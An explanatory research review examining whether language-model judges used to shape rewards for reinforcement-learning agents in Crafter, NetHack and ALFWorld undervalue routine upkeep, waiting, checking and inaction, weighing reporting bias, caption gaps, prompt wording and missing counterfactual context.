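# Undervaluing routine upkeep, waiting and inaction in language-model rewards for long tasks

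## What is claimed, and how does a language model's judgment become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each step, and over many attempts shifts toward behaviour that earns more reward. Deciding what to reward is hard for long tasks. An agent rewarded only for final success has almost nothing to learn from, but designing smaller rewards along the way takes expert knowledge, and those rewards rarely carry over to the next task. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used large language models to help decide what to reward, hoping that training on vast amounts of text has given the models some common sense about which events count as progress. This report calls a language model used this way the judge.

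Language-model judges may favour events that make good stories, such as kills, discoveries and new tools, over eating, resting, checking and waiting. An agent trained on their judgments would then be rewarded more for memorable events than for the routine acts that make those events possible. This is a hypothesis, and there is evidence for and against it.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to a simplified Minecraft, as a test for learning agents. One of its hardest goals is to collect a diamond. That takes an iron pickaxe, which takes wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace; the furnace takes stone, and stone takes a wooden pickaxe. Meanwhile the agent's water level keeps falling, so on a long search it has to leave the mountain repeatedly to drink at a lake. Suppose that a language model receives a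 one-line description of each action and has to pick out the good ones. It would presumably pick making the iron pickaxe, and it might pick the first drink. It might not pick the fourth drink, taken at the same lake with no diamond in sight, even though without it the agent may die of thirst before it finds one.

### The basic terms

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: given what the agent has observed, the policy assigns a probability to each thing it could do next. Training changes the policy. An episode is one play of the game, from the start to death, victory or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with distant ones counting for less:

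return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used 0.99 for their Crafter agents. At 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead is worth about 0.37 now, and one five hundred steps ahead is worth less than 0.01. At 0.999, the reward five hundred steps ahead would be worth about 0.61.

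Training aims to maximize expected return, not the reward at each step. An agent can therefore learn an action that earns no reward itself, such as drinking, if it leads to reward later. Whether the agent does learn it depends on credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions helped or hurt a later outcome. If the agent reaches a diamond at step 3,000, the drink at step 2,400 may have mattered more than the left turn at step 2,950, but the reward doesn't indicate which action mattered more.

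Extrinsic reward is the reward the environment supplies, such as points in a game. Intrinsic reward is anything the designer adds to that or puts in its place. For a long time the usual intrinsic reward was a bonus for novelty, which pushes the agent toward situations it has seldom met. But novel situations aren't necessarily useful, and Du and colleagues point out that a television showing static is an endless source of novelty. A reward derived from a judge is also intrinsic. Most systems multiply it by a weight, which sets how much the judge's verdicts count, and add the result to the extrinsic reward.

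### How a model becomes a source of reward

The judge can suggest goals. In Du and colleagues' ELLM system, a program writes a caption listing what the agent can see, what it is carrying, and any condition such as hunger. The judge receives the caption, a list of verbs and the question of what to do, and returns a few suggestions such as "chop tree". A second program describes what the agent then did. A smaller language model converts this description and each suggestion into vectors, and if their cosine similarity passes a threshold, the agent receives that similarity as its reward. If there are several suggestions, only the closest match counts.

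The judge can also compare pairs of texts. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which caption it preferred in pairs taken from recorded play of the dungeon game NetHack, allowing "neither" as an answer. They then trained a small network to give every caption a score that reproduces those choices. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two captions, the network's probability that a is preferred is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), so a caption that scores one point higher has about a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The score, after some further processing, is the reward. Because these scores are relative, if the judge regularly prefers a kill to a meal, the meal gets the lower score even though the judge never rated it as bad.

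A simpler method is to ask the judge whether a single caption is good. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes ONI, a system in which the judge labels a caption "helpful" or "unhelpful" for making progress, and the label becomes a reward of 1 or 0. The simplest version stores the labels in a lookup table and gives no reward for unlabelled captions. Another trains a classifier on the labels so that they carry over to similar captions, and a third ranks pairs of captions, much as Motif does. The judge works while the agent trains, and on Zheng and colleagues' hardware it often processed no more than 0.04 per cent of what the agents observed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no labels give the same reward for a few gold pieces as for a rare artefact. This might help with upkeep, since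 a meal labelled "helpful" would earn as much as a kill.

Finally, the judge can rate actions. Triantafyllidis, Christianos and Li (2023), in *Intrinsic Language-Guided Exploration for Complex Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, had GPT-4 rate each action open to the agent in its current state, from 0 to 1, by the future reward it was likely to bring. They stored the ratings for reuse and added them to the task's own reward with a weight that shrinks during training, so that the judge's mistakes matter less and less. They tested this on a simulated robot arm and a grid puzzle, neither of which involves food or water. The design is still relevant here because the judge can rate standing still as one of the available actions, even though it may produce no event to describe.

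Zheng and colleagues contrast this with another family of methods, in which the language model writes the reward as computer code. The model's judgment then goes into the program, and an action that the program has no term for earns no reward, however often the agent performs it.

### Crafter

Crafter generates a new world of 64 by 64 cells for every episode, and the agent sees only the part around it. The agent has levels for health, food, water and rest (also called energy). The last three fall over time. Drinking from a lake restores water, eating cows and ripe plants restores food, and sleeping restores rest. The agent is safer sleeping in an enclosed space, because more zombies appear at night. Health falls when food, water or rest reaches zero, and recovers when none is depleted. The agent dies when health reaches zero. An episode lasts at most 10,000 steps.

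Hafner defined 22 achievements, and the game gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent unlocks each of them in an episode. Many are steps toward better tools, but the list also includes drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant and waking up after sleep. The first drink earns as much as the first diamond, and later drinks earn nothing directly. A smaller component subtracts 0.1 for every health point lost and adds 0.1 for every point regained. Health has a maximum of nine points, so falling from full health to death subtracts 0.9, which is less than the reward for a single achievement, and there is no further penalty for dying. Dying lowers the agent's return mainly because the agent can't unlock any more achievements.

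Plants are the slowest part of the game. The agent collects a sapling (one achievement), places it in the ground (another), and then has to leave it to grow. The fruit may take many hundreds of steps to ripen, and eating it is a third achievement. The game gives no reward for waiting or for keeping monsters away from the sapling, although the fruit depends on both.

### NetHack

NetHack, first released in 1987 and displayed in text characters, is a much bigger game. The player descends through more than 50 dungeon levels, finds the Amulet of Yendor and brings it back out. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) made the game a training environment for agents without changing its rules. According to *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, a winning run can take hundreds of thousands of steps. The same paper lists sparse reward and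 difficult credit assignment among the reasons agents that learn from scratch do badly at NetHack.

Characters in NetHack get hungry and can starve. They eat rations, tins and the corpses of monsters, some of which are rotten or poisonous. Lost hit points come back slowly as turns pass, and Küttler and colleagues describe one command as "rest one move while doing nothing". Death ends the game, except for rare magical rescues, and their testing rules forbid saving and reloading. A player who skips a meal or starts a fight half healed may lose tens of thousands of turns of progress.

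NetHack also displays messages at the top of the screen about events such as a kill or a door that will not open. Klissarov and colleagues put the share of screens with such a message at 10 to 20 per cent. Their judge uses these messages as captions, so most moments in the game have no caption. Some captions describe setbacks, such as starving.

Küttler and colleagues supplied several tasks, each with its own extrinsic reward. In the score task, the agent receives the increase in the game's score, which early on comes mostly from killing monsters and going down levels. This reward therefore favors eventful play even without a language model. In the eat task, the agent receives the increase in its nutrition. Valkyries, who have to hunt for their food, slowly learned to do so and survived for 1,713 steps on average. But rewarding upkeep directly can also produce too much of it. Monks and tourists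 start with food in their packs, and Küttler and colleagues warn that these agents can fall into eating everything at the start, at some risk of choking to death.

With both games in view, five terms can be fixed.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | A discrete event with a name | Making an iron pickaxe; reaching a new dungeon level |
| Upkeep | Repeated acts that keep the agent able to continue | Drinking at a lake; eating a corpse; sleeping |
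| Checking | An act that gathers or confirms information and changes nothing else | Looking at what lies on the current square in NetHack |
| Waiting | Letting time pass because a later state will be better | Leaving a sapling until its fruit is ripe |
| Inaction | Choosing not to act because acting would make things worse | Avoiding early fights in NetHack, since a more experienced character meets stronger monsters |

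### Three separate claims

The complaint that language models undervalue upkeep can mean that the judge rates routine acts low, that the agent receives little reward for them, or that the trained agent does too few of them. People confuse these claims because a low rating seems to lead to a low reward, and a low reward to neglect. But each claim can be true without the others.

The reward an agent receives depends on the designers' rules as well as the judge's rating. The prompt that Du and colleagues wrote for ELLM includes "Drink water" among its examples of good suggestions, which encourages the judge to propose it. But ELLM removes any suggestion that the agent has already carried out in the same episode, so the fourth drink on the way to the diamond earns nothing from ELLM, however highly the judge rates drinking. Conversely, if the designers have added an extrinsic reward like the one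 in NetHack's eat task, the agent can be rewarded for eating even when the judge rates every meal as unhelpful.

An agent can learn upkeep that is not directly rewarded because, as noted above, it pursues return. Hafner trained one agent, DreamerV2, on Crafter's ordinary reward for 50 million steps, 50 times the standard budget. It learned to dig a shelter against the zombies and sometimes kept whole plantations of saplings for a steady supply of fruit, although only the first fruit eaten in each episode earned an achievement. In NetHack, agents that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the judge's reward alone stayed alive longer than agents trained on the game score. This is only indirect evidence of upkeep, since those agents also killed more monsters and gained more experience, and stronger characters live longer. Still, longer survival would be surprising if a judge's reward simply taught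 agents to neglect themselves.

An agent can also fail to learn a behaviour that is well rewarded. In the standard Crafter test, Hafner's DreamerV2 agent placed a sapling in 84.4 per cent of episodes but ate a plant in only 0.1 per cent, although the game gives a reward of 1 for each. Human experts also found eating the fruit hard, but they managed it in 8 per cent of their games, a third of the 24 per cent in which they placed a sapling. An agent that neglects waiting may therefore have a judge that undervalues it, or it may just find it hard to survive, guard a plant and link a reward to something it did hundreds of steps before. Agents sometimes neglect food even in a system with no language model, though the evidence is a small sample. Küttler and colleagues list the five best episodes for each of four kinds of character in the score task. Starvation ended four of the twenty episodes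 for agents that had a novelty bonus as well as the score, and none for agents without the bonus.

The claims also need different measurements. One can learn how a judge rates routine acts by showing it the captions and asking, and read the reward for each step from the agent's log. Behaviour is harder to measure, because the usual scores were not designed for it. Crafter's success rate records whether the agent unlocked an achievement at least once in an episode, so an agent that drinks once and dies of thirst gets the same mark for drinking as one that drinks twenty times. Causes of death can also be misleading. In Küttler and colleagues' experiments, starvation became a less common cause of death as training went on. They attributed this to the agents starting to descend and fight, and probably dying in combat before they could starve, rather than to the agents learning to eat.

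## Why might a language model pass over upkeep, waiting and checking?

A language-model judge could undervalue upkeep for four reasons. Its training text may be lopsided, the captions it receives may leave out relevant information, the designers' question may not cover upkeep, and it usually sees a single moment with nothing to compare it to. A better model might correct for lopsided training text, but the other three problems would mislead even a perfect judge.

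### Ordinary events are rare in text

People do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), called this reporting bias and illustrated it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" appears about fifteen times as often as "was on time". "Won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race", although races usually have at least as many losers as winners.

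Gordon and Van Durme gave two reasons why people write less about routine events. Writers leave out what readers can already assume, following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. Writers also choose subjects that interest people, and murder is more surprising and interesting than breathing. A kill in NetHack and a drink in Crafter probably differ in the same way, though Gordon and Van Durme's counts did not cover games.

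Their counts concern text. For a model to give drinking a low score as a result, it would have to absorb the distortion without correcting for it, and then treat what people seldom mention as unimportant.

The evidence is mixed on whether models absorb the tendency of text to leave out what is ordinary. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes likely events as underrepresented in text and unlikely ones as overrepresented, and concludes that models overcome this only to some extent. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of 521 objects. "Green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana", because people rarely need to say that a banana is yellow. Picking the colour that appears most often beside an object's name in Google's book collection gave the right answer 36 per cent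 of the time, and the small model GPT-2 did no better. The largest version of Google's PaLM, given five worked examples, reached 65 per cent. It reached 81 per cent on objects with a single typical colour, where people have the least reason to state the colour. Those models are now old, and they had already learned a good deal that text seldom states.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that models connecting images with text did poorly on before-and-after relations and on absence, and that more data and larger models did not fix this. It estimates that in a web collection of billions of captioned images, about 0.2 per cent of captions really express that something comes before or after something else, and about 0.1 per cent express an absence. Kamath and colleagues think colours are easier because a black shoe and a black horse look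 alike in colour, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Waiting depends on what comes after and inaction is a kind of absence, so both may be closer to these hard cases than to colours. This is an analogy, because the tests did not measure whether models recognise what matters.

The closest evidence on whether models treat rarely mentioned things as unimportant concerns wording. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with human graders, overrated sentences to which a language model assigns high probability. The correlation between likelihood and overrating was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 on descriptions of data, and slightly higher on grammar correction. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that language-model judges favoured text from models of their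 own family. Adjusting for how predictable the text was to the judge reduced that preference by 61 per cent, although the causal role of predictability "remains unresolved". Neither result predicts low scores for routine events, because a sentence such as "You drink some water" is itself likely, and a bias towards likely sentences might even raise its score.

Models seem to broadly agree on what is important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models by having them write summaries of set lengths and tracking which questions a reader could still answer from them. Models of different families and sizes made similar choices about what to keep, and these matched human judgments only weakly. If the same holds for game events, replacing one model judge with another would not remove a skew. The experiment did not test whether models rank eating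 and resting near the bottom.

### Text may teach the worth of upkeep anyway

Despite reporting bias, a current model has very probably learned that an explorer who doesn't eat will starve. Gordon and Van Durme also proposed that people report what they value even when it is unsurprising, and that reporting bias varies by genre. Writers of strategy guides and survival stories have good reason to discuss food and rest, because both can decide the outcome. Text also conveys routine indirectly. People rarely write that everyone sleeps every day, but "I hadn't slept in days" makes sense only if people usually do. In 2012, Gordon and Schubert used simple textual patterns to estimate how often people do things like eat a sandwich or go to sleep.

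But a model can have this knowledge and not use it when another option is more attractive. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text-only household game, at 116 moments when the agent was at the right place with an object it still had to clean, heat or cool. JEV, a commercial model that returns choices and scores instead of prose, put 63.8 per cent of its probability on setting the object down at once and 14.6 per cent on the step that had to come first. When the researchers removed the placing from the goal, leaving a goal such as "heat a mug", the share for the required step rose to 77.6 per cent. A general reminder to consider dependencies barely changed success for any of the six models. JEV was choosing actions, not judging them, so the result doesn't show how it would score a meal. But it weakens the argument that a model which knows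 about hunger will automatically give it enough weight.

### Nothing happens, so there is nothing to read

Most moments in NetHack have no caption, and resting to recover hit points can take many turns without producing one. A language model that scores only captions might therefore have no chance to reward patience, even if it would rate it highly.

Averted harm is harder to deal with. Suppose a Crafter agent walls itself in with stone before sleeping, and no zombie reaches it. The captions record that it placed stone, slept and woke up. Another agent sleeps in the open, happens to have a quiet night and also wakes up unhurt. The captions show that the first agent used a few steps and some stone, but not the attack that its wall prevented.

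The worth of a precaution can be written as

worth = (p₀ − p₁) × L − c

where p₀ is the chance of harm without the precaution, p₁ the chance with it, L the loss if the harm occurs, and c the cost of taking the precaution. Say that the wall cuts the chance of dying in the night from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, and that an agent that survives can expect to earn five more achievements. Before subtracting the cost, the wall is worth 0.18 × 5 = 0.9, nearly a whole achievement. Of the four quantities, only c appears in the captions. A reliable precaution also hides p₀, since an agent that always builds a wall produces no record of nights without one.

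Neglect can produce captions that a judge scores low, such as NetHack's messages about starving. An agent could learn to eat by learning to avoid these captions, but only if they earn less reward than a turn without a caption. With ONI's yes-or-no labels, an "unhelpful" caption doesn't earn less. The judge therefore doesn't directly penalize starving, although the agent still loses whatever reward it would have earned by staying alive.

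Human caption writers tend to make the same omissions. Kamath and colleagues point out that nobody captions a picture of a dog and a cat by saying there are no parrots. They found that carefully written instructions could get annotators to mention absences and the order of events. Game designers could similarly have the caption program report that a sapling has been growing for 300 steps, or that no monster came near during the night.

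### A question about progress can rule upkeep out

ONI and Motif both use a language model to judge progress. If progress means getting closer to the goal, the fourth drink on the way to a diamond isn't progress, because it restores the agent's water to its earlier level. The model could correctly predict that the agent would die without the drink and still judge that it wasn't progress.

A prompt can lead a language model to rate upkeep low. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes simulated characters whose memories a language model rates from 1 to 10 for poignancy. The prompt gives brushing teeth and making the bed as examples of a 1, and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model rated cleaning up the room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8. That scale is sensible for choosing which memories a character should recall, but as a reward it would teach the character to neglect chores such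 as cleaning its room.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of wording directly. They gave 462 complete ALFWorld records to JEV and asked it one of two questions about each action. One was how likely the task was to succeed if the agent took the action and then carried on as before. The other was whether the action made a useful contribution toward the goal.

| Type of action | Score when asked about eventual success | Score when asked about contribution |
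|---|---|---|
| Milestone (completes a subgoal) | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| Other | 0.604 | 0.440 |
| No-op (changes nothing and reveals nothing new) | 0.577 | 0.298 |

With the same model and records, the scores for different actions were nearly equal under one question and spread out under the other. The low scores for no-ops are correct here, since Liu, Zhu and colleagues counted only useless actions as no-ops. ALFWorld has no hunger or thirst, so the experiment can't show how either question affects the scores for upkeep.

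Designers have a reason to ask about contribution. A small language model trained on JEV's answers to that question, with the whole record visible, completed 82.9 per cent of tasks, against 69.3 per cent with the question about success and 72.8 per cent with no judge. Yet the question about success is better suited to crediting a drink, because a drink can raise the chance of finishing without bringing the goal any closer. The contribution prompt includes the warning that "Later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful", so a judge would have to recognise that a walk back to the lake was necessary before giving it credit.

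### One moment, without the alternative

An action's worth depends on what would have happened without it. Reinforcement learning expresses this as the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows its policy from s onward. A caption of the action describes a but often includes little information about s, and it gives neither expected return.

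In a simplified version of Crafter, the water level runs from 0 to 9, falls by one every 25 steps and rises by one with each drink. An agent beside a lake has 5 points of water and takes a drink. If it is about to leave on a 180-step trip for iron, 5 points would last 125 steps and it would lose health for the other 55, whereas four drinks would raise its water to 9, enough for 225 steps. If it will spend the next 100 steps building beside the lake, it could just as well drink later. The caption is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the agent needed to drink then.

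A perfect judge that sees only this caption can do no better than score it at the average value of a drink. That score is too low for the drink before the trip and too high for the idle one, though it doesn't necessarily undervalue drinking as a whole. If most drinks are not urgent, the average will be low, and the vital drink will seem trivial compared with a new pickaxe.

Checking has the same problem. A player who examines a corpse and finds it fresh eats it, as she would have without checking. The check was worthwhile because it could have changed her decision, but the record of a successful meal doesn't show that.

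Showing the judge what happened next helps with some of this. In one record that Liu, Zhu and colleagues examined, the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back. When JEV saw the record only up to the action it was scoring, it gave 0.79 to the premature placing and 0.20 to opening the microwave. When it saw the whole record, it gave 0.60 to the placing and 0.76 to opening the microwave. But opening the microwave led to a visible event, the heated mug, that explained its purpose, and a drink that prevents thirst leaves no such event in the record. To credit the drink, a judge would have to work out from the water level and the length of the trip what would have gone wrong without it. A capable model might manage this if the captions contained those numbers.

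### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different response when researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Expected result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias in the training text | Give the judge full information and a question that counts survival | Upkeep still scores too low, probably with several different judges |
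| Captions that skip quiet periods | Add elapsed time, the agent's condition and dangers that did not materialise | Waiting and resting earn more, while eating, which already had a caption, changes little |
| A question about progress | Ask whether the act makes the agent more likely to finish | The same judge scores the same upkeep captions higher |
| No view of the alternative | Show the same drink before a long trip and before a stay at the lake, with and without that context | Without context the scores match, and with it they separate |

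The causes can also act together, so a low score for a meal does not show which of them produced it. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias that missing information is unlikely to explain, because judges compared complete records from agents that could call software tools. When the tools were irrelevant to the request, judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary calls to one that answered directly. Wang and colleagues call this "Effort Bias" and attribute it to a learned assumption that more tool use means more help. Their account is qualitative, and a preference for visible effort is not the same as reporting bias. A judge with this preference might also undervalue inaction, choosing the busier course of action even when it can see both.

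## What did Crafter agents learn from goals suggested by a language model?

Du and colleagues first trained their ELLM agents in Crafter using only the language model's reward, not the game's. If those agents looked after themselves, it was because the language model suggested upkeep, the reward rule happened to favour it, or staying alive let them collect more reward.

### How a suggestion becomes a reward

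ELLM uses Codex, OpenAI's language model for writing computer code, to suggest goals. Codex receives a caption of the agent's situation along with two worked examples, and the agent earns a reward when its action closely matches one of the suggested goals. If a slightly thirsty agent stands at a lake with a cow nearby, Codex might suggest "Drink water" and "Attack cow".

Sentence-BERT, a small language model for comparing sentences, measures the match. Identical texts have a cosine similarity of 1, so an agent earns 1 both for drinking and for attacking the cow. Because all the goals on the list earn roughly the same, reporting bias could affect ELLM only by keeping goals such as drinking off the list.

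Du and colleagues also made the game's controls harder, so that common sense would be useful. The original Crafter has 17 actions, and one of them, "do", makes the agent drink, eat, attack or mine, depending on what it faces. They replaced "do" with verb-noun combinations, bringing the total to 260 actions. Many are pointless, such as "eat zombie" or "drink furnace", and an agent that seeks only novelty has no reason to avoid them.

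### Six achievements out of 22

ELLM agents unlocked an average of about 6 of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode. An "oracle" agent, rewarded by a hand-written program that recognised every sensible goal, unlocked about 9. Agents that pursued only novelty averaged fewer than 3. In 2023 this was good evidence that a language model's suggestions could lead an agent to useful behaviour without any score from the game.

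Du and colleagues report that ELLM agents typically learned to place crafting tables and attack cows, but typically didn't learn to make wooden swords. Cows matter for upkeep because they are food, although the prompt's example presents the cow as something to attack. The paper doesn't give separate success rates for drinking, sleeping, eating or planting.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the training helped agents learn seven further tasks: placing a table, attacking a cow, making a wooden sword, mining stone, chopping four trees in a row, collecting water and then chopping grass, and planting two saplings side by side. None of these requires an agent to eat, drink or sleep in response to its own needs. When the researchers continued training the same agents on the new rewards, the agents often lost useful habits, including moving around to interact with objects. The new rewards were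 lower than the agents had come to expect, so training made their usual actions less likely. Any habit of self-care would have been just as vulnerable. The researchers got better results by training new agents and letting the old ones choose half of the new agents' exploratory actions.

They also made the game easier. A table required one piece of wood instead of two, and the agent did more damage to its enemies. Shorter fights presumably reduce the agent's health less, so neglecting food and rest does it less harm. Without these changes, the methods ranked in the same order and most performed only slightly differently. This supports the ranking, but the comparison used achievement counts, which don't show whether agents ate or rested more when enemies were harder to kill.

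### What Codex could and could not suggest

Codex could suggest upkeep, since its prompt listed the verbs sleep, eat, attack, chop, drink, place, make and mine. The prompt also gave two examples containing seven good suggestions, including "Drink water" and "Eat plant". Du and colleagues found that the agent earned reward for ten different sensible actions, six of which were among those seven suggestions. The prompt's designers may therefore deserve as much credit as Codex for any reward the agents earned by drinking. Neither example included sleep, and Du and colleagues do not report how often Codex suggested it.

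They also tried a prompt with only two example goals, "Eat plant" and "Attack skeleton", and more written instructions, including one to use knowledge of Minecraft. The table shows the share of each kind of goal among those Codex suggested and among those agents earned reward for.

| Kind of goal | Suggested, original prompt | Rewarded, original prompt | Suggested, two-goal prompt | Rewarded, two-goal prompt |
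|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Against common sense, such as "attack plant" | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as mining stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible in Crafter, such as "make path" | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

The agents unlocked about as many achievements with the two-goal prompt, although Codex's suggestions were much worse. The number of achievements is therefore a poor measure of the judge's quality.

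Some of the "wrong for the situation" goals may have been sensible. Du and colleagues give the example of a suggestion to drink water when no water is in view. That is good advice for a thirsty agent deep in a mountain, but ELLM could not reward any step of the walk to the lake. Crafter's actions include four moves and "do nothing", but Du and colleagues left all five out of the list of verbs that the prompt allowed Codex to use. Codex therefore could not suggest walking back to the lake, or standing still while a plant ripened. Because the design excluded inaction from the start, the ELLM results are not evidence about whether a language model undervalues it.

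The agents learned to walk anyway, because walking to a tree or a cow leads to a reward within a few steps, while waiting for fruit leads to one only after hundreds.

The captions did not show how urgent a need was. The program that writes them describes the agent as "hungry" whenever its food level is below the maximum of 9, so an agent at 8 and an agent at 1 get the same word. Du and colleagues also stored Codex's answers and reused them for identical captions, so both agents would usually get the same suggestions. Neither of the prompt's examples mentions hunger, thirst or tiredness, so Codex had no sample answer for an agent with those needs.

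ELLM also rewards an agent for trying an action in front of the right object, whether or not the action works. As a result, agents earned reward for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe. An agent could presumably collect the "eat plant" reward by trying to eat a sapling that had no fruit yet, and it would then have no reason to guard the plant until it ripened.

In one variant, Du and colleagues replaced the program that describes actions with a model trained on 847 human and 900 synthetic descriptions. One of the human descriptions was for idleness, "You just stared at the sea." People described chopping grass by its result, collecting a sapling, and Sentence-BERT never matched this to the goal "chop grass". Agents therefore earned no reward for chopping grass, the first step toward growing food, even when Codex had suggested it.

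### The missing wooden pickaxe

Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. Du and colleagues warn that a gap like this can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill. In Crafter, everything from stone to diamonds depends on the wooden pickaxe, so an agent that never makes one misses half of the 22 achievements, counting the pickaxe itself.

Four of the other eleven are upkeep: drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant and waking up. The remaining seven are collecting wood, collecting a sapling, planting it, placing a table, making a wooden sword, killing a zombie and killing a skeleton. An agent could average six achievements with all four kinds of upkeep or with none, so ELLM's average doesn't show whether its agents did any upkeep.

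Codex suggested "make diamond", which Du and colleagues list as nonsensical, but left out the wooden pickaxe, the first tool needed to get a diamond. This may not be evidence that language models skip dull prerequisites, because a new tool is a milestone, the kind of event that a judge that prefers good stories should favor.

Missing information better explains why Codex didn't suggest making a wooden pickaxe. Du and colleagues list this omission among errors that often come from a lack of knowledge about the game. Their main prompt doesn't mention Minecraft, and it lists the verbs but not the objects the agent can make. Nearly all the suggestions they print combine a listed verb with something a caption could name, such as a tree, grass or a diamond. A wooden pickaxe appears in the caption only once the agent is carrying one, when the suggestion is no longer useful. If Codex suggested the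 pickaxe once the prompt listed the craftable objects, that would confirm the explanation.

Du and colleagues propose several fixes, including adding a novelty reward to the judge's reward, listing past achievements in the prompt, and supplying facts about the game. The novelty reward could help with the pickaxe, since making one is a new event, but it would do much less to encourage a fourth drink at the same lake.

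### Stronger models, asked about exploration

Liu, Huan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a similar job in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*. Their system, DLLM, includes a world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will see and what reward it will receive. The agent practises on imagined sequences of 15 steps. Every ten steps of real play, the language model suggests five goals, and the agent earns a reward in addition to the game's own when an imagined step resembles one of them.

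DLLM's prompt asks for the five goals that would best "maximize its game exploration" and tells the judge to consider how much each action matters for achievements. Its example goals are to collect wood, place a table, collect stone, attack a cow and attack a zombie. Of these, only attacking the cow is upkeep. The caption still mentions hunger, using ELLM's rule, but as with the prompts that ask about progress, a judge that answers well may have little reason to suggest drinking.

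The researchers' measure of a good goal is biased in the same way. They call a goal "novel" if the agent could achieve it now and has not yet done so in the current episode. A second drink in the same episode therefore never counts, however thirsty the agent is. By this measure, 17.44 per cent of GPT-3.5's goals and 38.15 per cent of GPT-4's were novel.

With GPT-4 as the judge, DLLM reached a Crafter score of 38.1 after five million steps, against 50.5 for human experts. This score is the summary figure that Hafner defined for the game:

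score = exp( (1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i, as a percentage. The logarithm makes gains on rare achievements count much more than gains on common ones. DLLM with GPT-4 scored 26.4 after one million steps. If an agent with that score began to eat a plant in 8 per cent of episodes instead of 0.1 per cent, its score would rise to about 29.1. If it began to drink in 99 per cent of episodes instead of 90, its score would rise only to about 26.5. Reliable drinking could greatly improve survival but barely raise the score, except through the later achievements it makes possible.

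Liu, Huan and colleagues chart success rates for individual achievements after one million steps. The chart omits four of the 22 achievements because none of the four systems tested unlocked them. Three of these, collecting the diamond and making the two iron tools, come at the end of long chains of crafting. The fourth, eating a plant, needs only a sapling, a place to put it and enough time. Place Plant is on the chart, so at least one system planted saplings but never ate the fruit. One of the systems, a learning algorithm called Achievement Distillation, had no language model suggesting goals and never ate a plant either, so the failure is at least partly due to how hard waiting is to learn.

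The chart for five million steps covers all 22 achievements, including drinking, waking up and eating a plant. It has no printed values, and its scale is logarithmic, running from 0.01 to 100 per cent, so the difference between drinking in half of all episodes and drinking in every episode takes up about a thirteenth of the height. The researchers single out stone tools and iron in their comments.

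DLLM's design also makes waiting harder to learn. Liu, Huan and colleagues count the judge's reward only within the 15 imagined steps. A sapling takes many hundreds of steps to bear fruit, so the judge's reward for eating the fruit can't influence the decision to plant or protect the sapling. Only the game's reward can, through the agent's learned estimate of later rewards.

In one of their experiments, GPT-4 suggested goals without any information about the agent, and the score after one million steps fell from 26.4 to 19.2. The missing information included the agent's inventory and surroundings as well as its hunger and thirst, so the drop can't be attributed to upkeep. In another, the researchers doubled the weight on the judge's reward and the score fell to 20.3. They concluded that the agent was pursuing that reward at the expense of the game's.

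### Reward code that forgets ripeness

In *From Laws to Motivation* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote Crafter rewards as code. The researchers recorded human players succeeding ten times and failing ten times at each achievement. From these records, the model, DeepSeek-V2, inferred what each action requires and what the player loses and gains by it. It then wrote a short function for each action that checked whether the action was valid at that moment. The agent earned 1 point for the first valid use of each action.

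Each upkeep action received the same reward as making an iron pickaxe. The drinking function checks only whether drinking is possible, so it gives a reward whenever the agent faces water, even if the agent is not thirsty. The sleeping function gives a reward whenever energy is below 9, even if zombies are near.

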